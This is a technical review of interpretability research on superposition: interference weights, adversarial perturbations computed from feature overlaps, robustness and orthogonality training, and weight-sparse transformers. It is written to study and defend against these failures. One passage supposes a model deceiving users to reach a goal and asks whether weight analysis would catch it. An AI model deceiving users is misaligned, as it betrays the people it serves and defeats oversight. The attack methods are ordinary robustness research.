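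None of the model's three paths gives the right answer alone. The direct path from the current token scores " Mrs" highest, the attention heads score "ely" highest, and the neurons score "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high and their errors differ. This is a kind of correction, but it depends on the other paths giving "utions" a low score, which training ensured only for contexts like those in the data. We also can't tell from a one-layer model whether a later layer would have removed the errors before the output.

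Both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were useful and connected it to fragments of Chinese characters. For a latent that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, the largest weights connected it to Arabic script and were ineffective and harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the more effective ones.

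A latent for line breaks had its largest positive direct-path weights from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. But attention also carried position information to the latent, and this almost cancelled the direct path's effect in the 271 contexts that Turner and colleagues examined. An input that changes where the attention heads attend could presumably upset this balance, although Turner and colleagues did not test that.

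Across the whole model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765, almost half were helpful on average, and their total help was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones.

Most of the weights could also be removed with little effect on performance. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Performance was much worse when only 1 percent remained, which was about as many weights as the original model had parameters. Turner and colleagues had hoped to find a small set of weights that a person could read like a program. They attribute the failure to using tokens and latents as units and suspect that better units exist.

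### Can interference weights be ignored?

Olah and colleagues think researchers can quite likely ignore interference weights when studying alignment, though not when studying failures such as adversarial examples. They are not fully convinced of this claim and say it needs serious scrutiny. They suspect that understanding a whole network from its weights may depend on whether the claim is true.

Their reason is that these weights are essentially noise and serve no purpose in training. A consistent harmful behaviour, such as deceiving users to reach a goal, would presumably need many weights working together, and noise is unlikely to provide them. Turner and colleagues' results fit this view on ordinary text, where the weights with the strongest effects were the useful ones.

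But this evidence is poorly suited to judging rare cases, because Turner and colleagues computed the effectiveness scores on the training corpus and tested the reduced model on a held-out part of the same corpus. In the formula for effectiveness, w is fixed, while s and p depend on the text. Suppose a weight adds 3 to the score of a wrong token. If the token's probability is 0.001, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.001 nats. If the other paths fail to suppress the token on an unusual text and its probability is 0.3, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.34 nats.

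Averaging over tokens hides large effects that occur only on rare inputs. The cutoff for removing 70 percent of the weights was an effectiveness of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. A weight that changes the output by one nat on only one token in ten billion would fall below that cutoff, and a sample of 537 million tokens would probably not contain such a token.

About 16 million virtual weights in the one-layer model, nearly 5 percent of the total, had no measured effect on any token. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, connect features that never fired together in millions of tokens. An input that activates two such features together would use the weight between them for the first time, and no score based on common text can predict the result.

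Analysing only the useful weights also misses cases where interference activates a useful circuit. Suppose an interference weight activates an "Arabic text" feature on a French document. Even if every weight leading out of that feature is useful, the network would then process the document partly as Arabic. The analysis would correctly describe what the network does with the feature, but would predict that the feature stays off. Linsefors and Bushnaq found that this kind of leak into idle circuits was the main source of error in their construction.

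So the claim may be right about what a network has learned to do but wrong about when the network does it. The one-layer model is small enough to test this directly, but Turner and colleagues do not report such a test. Researchers could run the full model and the reduced one on texts that mix languages, code and formats in ways that the corpus doesn't, and compare their predictions token by token. If the predictions differed about as little as they do on held-out text, ignoring the removed weights would be much easier to defend. If they differed far more, the removed weights would matter on the kind of inputs that the scores left out.

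## Can inputs be found that force false activations?

Researchers can find inputs that force false activations, at least in small networks whose feature directions they know. In these networks, the overlaps between feature directions determine which small change to an input does the most damage, and a search finds almost exactly that change. Attacks on image classifiers show a similar pattern, but classifiers whose output classes overlap much less are about as easy to fool.

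An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misreads it but a person would not. The change is called a perturbation. Adversarial examples are a good test of the theory because, if overlaps cause false activations, anyone who knows the overlaps should be able to calculate the most harmful perturbation in advance.

### Many small changes that add up

In the toy model, the readout of a feature is the inner product of the input with that feature's row in WᵀW, the table of overlaps between features. Without superposition, the row contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so only the feature itself can raise its readout. With superposition, the zeros become small positive and negative numbers. Someone can then raise the readout by changing every feature in proportion to its overlap, increasing those with positive overlaps and decreasing those with negative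 ones, so that every change adds to the readout. No other perturbation of the same length raises the readout as much. The increase equals the length of the perturbation times the length of the row.

With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the row has a length of about 15.6, even without the feature's own entry. An input with 25 features at value 1 has length 5. A perturbation a tenth as long could raise an absent feature's readout by 7.8, nearly eight times what the real feature would contribute at value 1. It would change a typical feature by only 0.0005. If the perturbation can only raise features, it could increase the readout by about 5.5. The earlier worst-case bounds don't rule this out, because they cover inputs with at most k active features, and this perturbation activates hundreds of thousands very slightly.

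The calculation assumes that an attacker can set each feature separately, which is rarely possible by editing an image or a text. In the toy model, though, the features are the input, so an attacker can set them directly. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, which also determines the length of the row.

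They first looked for perturbations by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the error fastest. This worked badly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were at zero about 99 percent of the time, so small changes to the input had no effect on the error. They calculated the perturbations from WᵀW instead. When a search finds no harmful perturbations, the search method may therefore be at fault.

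More data would not remove the weakness, because superposition remains the best solution for sparse features however many examples the network sees. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

### A task with a known right answer

It's often hard to say whether a perturbed input still belongs to its original class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then scores each class by reading along that class's direction. A wrong class getting the highest score is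 the equivalent of a false activation. After each perturbation, the researchers recalculated the total evidence for each class, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

Suppose the right class is a, the attacker wants the answer b, and the network reads these classes along the directions w_a and w_b. If input number i adds to the activation vector along vᵢ, the best perturbation of a given length changes that number in proportion to

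vᵢ · (w_b − w_a).

This is because b's lead over a changes by the sum of these overlaps, each multiplied by the change in its input number. For an input change of fixed length, the sum is largest when the individual changes are proportional to the overlaps.

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate the formula with three classes in a plane. Class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 points along (0.71, 0.71), it overlaps equally with both, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points along (0.71, −0.71), its product with the attack is −1.41, compared with −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2, so the attack changes the evidence for the uninvolved class the most. Both networks store three classes in two dimensions, so the arrangement of the classes determines the attack, rather than the amount of compression.

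The researchers then ran a standard gradient search without the formula and compared its perturbations with the calculated ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random perturbations scored 0. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout made almost no difference. Two search methods that don't use the network's gradients matched less closely, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 on the largest task.

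These high numbers are weaker evidence than they look. In a linear network, a gradient search moves in nearly the direction the formula gives whether or not the classes overlap, so the match mostly shows that the search works.

The experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because if the evidence for different classes never mixes, a perturbation that changes the network's answer also changes the right answer. In another experiment, raising the number of classes from two to eight in a two-dimensional network lowered accuracy under attack from 98.7 to 11.1 percent. With five dimensions and the same ratios of classes to dimensions, accuracy fell from 92.0 to 33.5 percent, so the wider network was more robust at high compression.

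### Why perturbations transfer between networks

A perturbation made for one network often fools another that was trained separately. This may be because the formula contains only inner products, which stay the same when all the feature directions rotate together. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best perturbations.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on networks with seven classes in two dimensions. They varied which classes tended to have evidence in the same input and trained ten networks on each kind of data, each from a different random starting point.

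| Data | Attacks that also fooled another network |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each class independent | 5% |
| Classes in pairs that occur together | 33% |
| Classes in a ring, with neighbours often occurring together | 98% |

The arrangements became more alike in the same order. Independent data allowed many equally good arrangements, and each network ended up with a different one, while data in a ring allowed only a few.

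Interference may not be just noise. Olah and colleagues found that interference weights in one toy network didn't predict those in another, but the features in those networks were independent of one another. Concepts in real text and images are heavily correlated, so interference in real models may be more systematic. If so, the same odd combination of concepts could cause the same false activation in many models.

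### Image classifiers

Nobody knows all the features in a real image classifier, but its last layer has one readout direction for each class, which anyone with the weights can extract. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on four image datasets. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width.

They couldn't calculate the best perturbation through twelve nonlinear layers, so they measured how much each attack raised or lowered the scores of the other classes. For example, an attack that makes a truck look like a car also changes the scores for horse and ship. They compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps among the class directions. They left out the two classes involved in the attack because including them would have guaranteed some agreement.

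The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
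| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell steadily from 0.89 to 0.16 as the layer widened and the overlap shrank. The same thing happened on the other three sets of pictures and with two other kinds of network. With 100 classes, for example, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34.

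The effect also appeared without a narrow layer. Weight decay pushes a network to use fewer dimensions than it has. With light weight decay, 29 directions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in a layer of 384 dimensions, and the correlation was 0.14. With 20 times as much weight decay, six were enough, and the correlation rose to 0.79. Ordinary training settings can therefore cause the same kind of crowding as a narrow layer.

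But the correlation measures the pattern of an attack's side effects and is weak evidence of how easily the attack succeeds. In a layer with two dimensions, the activation vector can move only within a plane, and its movement determines the scores of all eight bystanders, so almost any move from "truck" towards "car" will produce roughly the predicted side effects. In ten dimensions, the classes can spread out evenly, so each bystander overlaps about equally with both classes involved and there is hardly any side effect to predict.

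The last column of the table measures success directly, and it barely changes. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack doesn't follow accuracy on clean images, so the weakness isn't just due to small networks being worse at everything. Their reading is fair, but the column also counts against a simple version of their theory. The narrowest network kept about 20 percent of its correct answers under attack, while the widest kept about 15 percent, although its classes overlapped only a fifth as much. Overlap between classes therefore can't be the main reason the widest network was so easy to fool. Features in its earlier layers may have overlapped heavily, but nobody measured that overlap.

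The pattern of overlaps may also depend on the network's limited accuracy. A model pretrained on millions of other images reached almost perfect accuracy after further training on CIFAR-10, and its classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. The consistent patterns in the other networks probably reflect which classes those networks separated poorly.

### Features inside a network

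Classifier classes are unusual features because there are few of them, every image belongs to exactly one, and the network compares their scores instead of applying a threshold to each. A "dog" feature in the middle of a language model differs in all three ways.

Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt to test this on intermediate features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used existing SAEs with 49,152 latents for layers of 768 dimensions, and 10,000 images that they had successfully attacked. When they replaced the activations of an early or middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model still misclassified 98 to 99 percent of the attacked images. At the last layer it misclassified 89 percent, but the reconstruction also made 14 percent of its answers on clean images wrong. The latents therefore capture most of what fools the model, which fits the idea that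 a perturbation activates ordinary features at the wrong time. The experiment doesn't show that overlap between features activated them, and the researchers present it only as a trial of the method.

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence for language models. It pairs SAE latents that have unrelated labels but overlapping directions, using two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. Pushing a model's activations along one latent's direction made words associated with the other more likely, and larger overlaps had larger effects. The overlap itself guarantees that the push raises the other latent's readout. More notably, the model's later layers responded to that increase instead of removing it.

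Real inputs can't push activations along a chosen direction, so Gong and colleagues also tried adding ordinary text that activated the unrelated latent. On their main measure, the effect was about a tenth as large. For some kinds of concept, text chosen for its high overlap did no better than random text. Only some of the patterns carried over to larger models.

Some of these pairs may be related. Two language models judged hundreds of thousands of overlapping pairs that occurred in both small models, and at least one of the two judges identified a plausible indirect connection in 28 percent of the pairs. In another test, a model was asked to pick the more closely related of two pairs. Both had equally dissimilar labels, but one had much more overlap. The model chose the pair with more overlap 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So some of the apparent interference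 is probably a relationship that the labels missed, like the one between "Beatles" and the band members' surnames.

### Other explanations of adversarial examples

An old argument shows that a network can be vulnerable without superposition. Take a detector that adds up the 3,072 colour values of a small image, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by 30.7. The detector has only one feature, so interference can't be the cause. The perturbation works because it combines thousands of tiny changes to the input, just as the attack on the toy model combines thousands of tiny overlaps.

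The best-known rival account is that the network correctly detects faint patterns in the image that people don't notice but that help predict the class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls such a pattern non-robust if a tiny perturbation can make it point to a different class, and reports that medical images are full of them.

The main evidence is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), described in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked like nonsense to people, but the network still learned to classify ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are really associated with the class.

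If this account is right, many adversarial examples are not false activations in the sense used here. When a "dog" feature fires on a faint texture in a picture of a truck, it may be because the feature has always responded to that texture, which is common in pictures of dogs, and the label "dog" was too narrow.

Interference and narrow labels can occur in the same network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a pattern is brittle or robust depends on how the network stores it, since the same pattern is harder to exploit if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that determine the network's answer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also describes "adversarial bugs", which are adversarial examples that use no non-robust features.

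A third kind of explanation is that the region a network assigns to a concept is too large. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates that natural pictures of dogs, cats or aeroplanes vary in only about 20 dimensions, whereas the set of inputs that a network confidently calls "dog" has orders of magnitude more. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the vast majority of the inputs the network calls dogs would not look like dogs to anyone. Superposition could be one cause of the oversized region, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

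*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* makes the strongest claim for superposition, suggesting that it may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, and expect it to matter most where a network is short of dimensions. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary. This conclusion seems right, since the clean results come from linear networks and the widest classifier remained just as easy to fool.

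### Searched-for inputs and natural ones

A successful search shows that a harmful input exists, but not that anyone will come across it by accident. In the example with a million features, the best perturbation of length 0.5 raises an absent feature's readout by 7.8. A random perturbation of the same length typically moves it by about 0.008, a thousand times less. To reach a threshold of 0.5, it would have to move the readout by 64 standard deviations, which will never happen.

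The experiments on images gave similar results. With random noise, CLIP still gave correct answers 98 percent of the time on images where an attack always succeeded. In the CIFAR-10 networks, ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated bad weather reduced the number of correct answers by about 13 to 15 percent at every width. A fivefold difference in overlap had no visible effect on this loss.

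Costa and Tolooshams distinguish overlap between latents from effective interference, which also depends on how often the latents fire together. This distinction explains the gap, because a search chooses which latents to combine and how strongly, so it reveals their overlap but not how often they fire together. Two networks with the same overlaps could be equally easy to attack but have very different rates of false activation in everyday use.

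False activations could be far more common on natural inputs than under random perturbations, because the features active in a natural input are often related. Blurred photographs don't test this, since they contain the same objects as the originals.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified natural test images on which ordinary classifiers do worse than classifiers trained to resist attacks. It attributes these errors to non-robust features, however, so the images are evidence for the main rival to the interference account.

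## Does training for robustness or orthogonality remove interference?

Training can reduce the overlap between features, but the model then usually stores fewer features or needs far more computation. Training on adversarial inputs reduces overlap in toy models and has mixed effects in image classifiers. Penalizing overlap in a small language model made its features easier to edit one at a time. Researchers have hardly tested whether these methods reduce false activations on unusual inputs, so most claims about this are inferences.

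### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training mixes attacked inputs into a network's training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis used it to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack and whether resistance to attack reduces superposition. They used the toy model with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions.

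They first trained 30 ordinary networks on data of differing sparsity, ranging from every feature being present on every input to each being present on a tenth of the inputs. They estimated the number of features stored per dimension as the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions divided by the number of dimensions. They attacked each input by adding a little noise, so that ReLUs stuck at zero would not hide useful changes, and then moving it by a tenth of the average input length in the direction that raised the error fastest.

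Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the network stored its features as opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip but suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. The dip may occur because opposite pairs have no positive overlaps. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues calculate from WᵀW, superposition and vulnerability correlated at about 0.99.

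Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so this comparison doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore retrained the networks at the same sparsities, with half of the loss computed on attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the retrained networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They were often even harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would suggest.

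In a pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. On an attacked input, the ordinary network activated many overlapping features, while the robust one activated about as few as on a clean input. This is a direct observation of false activations in one case, but Gorton and Lewis did not count how often this happens.

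### What worst-case training covers

Gorton and Lewis explain the result by contrasting two goals. Ordinary training minimizes the average interference over the training data. Adversarial training is closer to minimizing the maximum:

minimize over weights [ maximum over off-distribution data of (average interference) ].

An overlap between two features that rarely occur together has almost no effect under the first goal but can determine the result under the second. They offer this as an intuition, not a derivation.

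Adversarial training achieves less than the formula implies, because the training attacks only make small changes to ordinary inputs. In the pentagon, suppose the threshold is 0.47 instead of 0.4, and one feature is active at value 1. A neighbour's readout is then 0.309, and a change of length 0.1 to the input can raise it by at most 0.158, to 0.467, so no attack of this size makes an absent feature fire. But when features 1 and 3 are both fully on, feature 2 has a readout of 0.618 and still fires. Adversarial training would be unlikely to fix this unless the pair occurred in the data.

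Resistance to small changes also limits how many features a network can store. In the example with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, a perturbation can shift the readout by 15.6 times the perturbation's length. For evenly spread directions of length 1, this factor is the square root of the number of features per dimension, so halving it would mean storing only 250,000 features. Gorton and Lewis likewise conclude that, if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, a network can become robust only by giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides.

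### Which features robust training drops

Gorton and Lewis's estimate of features per dimension can fall because a network drops features or because it shortens their directions. Adam Elimadi separated the two in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the same toy model and counting a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. At four sparsity levels, with each feature active on 10 to 22 percent of inputs, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones.

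This effect may not extend to very rare features. When each feature was active on at most 2 percent of inputs, both kinds of network kept all 100 features. If 50 of a million features are active at a time in a language model, a typical feature is active on one input in 20,000, far below the range where Elimadi and Gorton and Lewis saw superposition fall.

Elimadi then tested whether the dropped features are the non-robust ones. The data had 30 strong features, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level. The ordinary networks dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

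The experiment's design almost guarantees this exact match. At the sparsest level, about three strong features are active on an input, each with a value between 5.4 and 6, so the average input has a length of about 9.5. The attack may change an input by up to a tenth of that length, which is nearly five times the largest value a weak feature can have, so it can erase or add any weak feature. The weak features also make up only about 0.3 percent of the total squared value that the network has to reconstruct, so dropping them adds little error. The result shows that robust training discards signals smaller than the attack, but not that it would discard real non-robust features, which may be useful and numerous.

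Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more interference than the kept ones, but the definition of interference is doubtful. The printed formula uses WWᵀ, where W has 20 rows and 100 columns, so it gives a 20-by-20 table comparing hidden units. The overlaps between features are in the 100-by-100 table WᵀW. The next step sorts the totals into kept and dropped features, which makes sense only with 100 rows, so the formula may be a misprint. The code printed with it only generates the data, so it doesn't show which table was used.

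Even with the right table, the measure can mislead. It adds up each feature's signed overlaps with the others, and this total is exactly −1 for every member of any set of length-1 directions that add up to zero. Elimadi interprets a total near −1 as a sign of opposite pairs, but the pentagon also gives 2 × 0.309 − 2 × 0.809 = −1, and its neighbours overlap positively and can make each other fire. An arrangement with false activations can therefore have the same total as one without them, and Elimadi did not count false activations directly.

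### Mixed evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly in real image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They trained SAEs on each version's activations. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

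They argue that more superposition makes an SAE's task harder, since there are more features to learn and more of them active at once. They could think of no explanation for the better reconstruction other than reduced superposition. But a network that ignores fine detail may have less varied activations, which would be easier to reconstruct even if its remaining features overlapped as much as before.

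They also counted active latents on 100,000 images. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong multi-step attack raised the average count from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. Earlier in the network, the strong attack raised the count by 12 to 39 percent. Interference that builds up from layer to layer would produce this pattern, but the extra latents might also be correct responses to faint patterns, or SAE errors on images unlike the SAE's training data. Gorton and Lewis give no separate counts for the robust networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training reduces the extra activations.

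Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. Their measure starts with the share pᵢ of an SAE's total activation that belongs to latent i. They then compute the entropy of these shares and turn it into a number of effective features:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, F = e^H.

F is 5 if five latents have equal shares, and smaller if their shares are unequal. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer can't keep its effective features separate. In toy models with 20 features and five neurons, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values taken from the models' weights.

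Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained small networks and ResNet-18 on pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, using attacks of several strengths. Whether this raised or lowered the number of effective features depended on how hard the task was for a network of that size. Training raised the number to as much as twice the original with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60 percent with ten. Single-layer networks with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many, but the late gains vanished when the network was a quarter as wide.

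Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while a network short of capacity has to drop some. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is a demanding task for a ResNet18. Nobody has tested this directly with the same measure on both tasks. Bereska and colleagues also report patterns they can't explain, such as feature counts that rise under weak attacks and fall below their starting point under strong ones.

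F is poorly suited to questions about rare inputs because it gives little weight to rarely used latents. Suppose 500 common latents share 99 percent of the activation equally, and 10,000 rare ones share the remaining 1 percent. F is then about 545, so a layer with 512 neurons would seem to have almost no superposition even though it stores 10,500 features. The statistical tests also pool counts from clean and attacked inputs, so a rise in F could come from new features or from more false activations of existing ones. Bereska and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, and they recommend using F only to compare networks.

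Shi and colleagues list as an open question whether a network of fixed size can have less overlap between features and become more robust without performing worse on its task. The question is hard to settle with adversarial training, which changes both which features a network stores and how they overlap.

### Penalizing overlap

A more direct approach is to constrain the feature directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained a toy classifier while keeping one class's direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. But a layer in superposition can't keep all its feature directions perpendicular to one another.

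Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried a weaker constraint on Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model. They took an existing SAE with 65,536 latents for a layer of 2,304 dimensions and continued its training with a penalty on the squared overlaps between latent directions, computed at each step for 1,024 randomly chosen latents. They then froze the directions, inserted the SAE after layer 13 so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the language model around it. Both rounds of training used mathematics problems.

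Stronger penalties reduced overlap without significantly changing accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. To test whether they could change one feature without disturbing others, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents that stood for men's first names. They switched off the latent for the name in a problem and switched on another, in 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The model used the new name in 74.9 percent of its answers with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2 percent without one, and solved the problems about equally often. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, also used the right name more often with a penalty.

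Other measures were less consistent. Miller and colleagues compared the wording of the answers and the active latents before and after each swap of names. Both changed slightly less with the strongest penalty than with no penalty, but more with the two weaker ones.

The bound on average squared overlap implies that 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions can have at most about 3.5 percent less total squared overlap than random directions. Such a penalty can therefore remove the extra overlap that SAE training introduces, but not much more unless the model uses fewer latents. The model with the strongest penalty used only about two-thirds as many latents as the model without one. As with adversarial training, interference fell partly because there were fewer features.

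For rare inputs, the penalty has an advantage over ordinary training because it applies equally to pairs of latents that often fire together and pairs that never do in the data. The inserted SAE also passes on at most 20 latents per token on every input, and worst-case guarantees need a limit like this.

The penalty does not guarantee low interference, however, because it reduces total overlap rather than the largest overlap, and nothing limits how strong a latent can be. False activations can also occur earlier, when the SAE chooses its 20 latents from the activations of a layer that has no such limit. Miller and colleagues did not test whether latents fire when their concepts are absent, and they leave open whether the method would reduce vulnerability to attacks. Any benefit on unusual inputs is therefore inferred from the geometry.

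### Networks with few connections

Another approach limits the network's weights instead of its feature directions. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from a finished model, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI with nearly all weights zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

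The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss. The part for closing strings had 12 units and nine connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, partly because graphics chips are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried coupling a sparse model to an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate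 activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. This method might let researchers study an ordinary model without replacing it, but the result is preliminary.

Sparse weights reduced superposition but did not eliminate it. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues think that a little superposition among small groups of units may always be useful to a model, or that much wider models might eliminate it.

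Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined how many of the remaining weights have a single recognizable role. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a short rule describing where in the text the removal changed the transformer's predictions. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25 percent.

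On held-out text, rules reliably passed for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. For a second pair of models, with the same architecture but different sparsity, the figures were 9.6 and 1.5 percent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took the held-out text from the same distribution as the text used to write the rules, so the test provides little evidence about rare inputs. A rule can also pass without covering up to a quarter of a weight's effect, which could include the unusual cases.

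Gao and colleagues observed failures on unusual inputs in a task where the model must close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. They found that one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another activates a "nested list" unit if the average is high enough. From this they predicted two failures and confirmed them in the complete model. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Making a nested list very long diluted the average, so the model closed it with only one.

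In the first failure, the model treats a flat list as nested on an off-distribution input. Overlap between features did not cause this false activation. The unit labelled "nested list" responds to the proportion of opening brackets in the text, which matches nesting on ordinary code, so the label was too narrow. Sparse weights didn't prevent this kind of error, but they made it possible to find by reading the circuit instead of searching through inputs.

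## Do features in language models respond to unrelated things at weak activations?

Features extracted from language models often respond to unrelated text when they are weakly active. One well-studied feature responds almost only to Arabic script at high activations but mostly to other text when it is barely active. Weak activations are rarely random, though, and nobody has measured how many of them come from interference.

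### Labels written from the strongest examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that labels written from the strongest examples can be badly wrong. BERT is an early language model from Google that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each last-layer neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences with the highest values in a collection.

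On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect people asking what a song means. On the Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they showed characters taking documents or business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Looking at any one collection alone would have suggested a convincing label for the neuron. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

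Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions, and 14 percent of random sets of ten sentences. A coherent list of top examples for a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector alone.

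These were all top examples, but the result also bears on weak activations. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared collections in pairs, the ranges of the top ten values overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one collection scored higher than all ten from the other, so someone who pooled the two collections would have seen only one meaning at the top, with the other somewhere at lower activations.

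Some directions kept a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 percent of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

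### How specificity changes with strength

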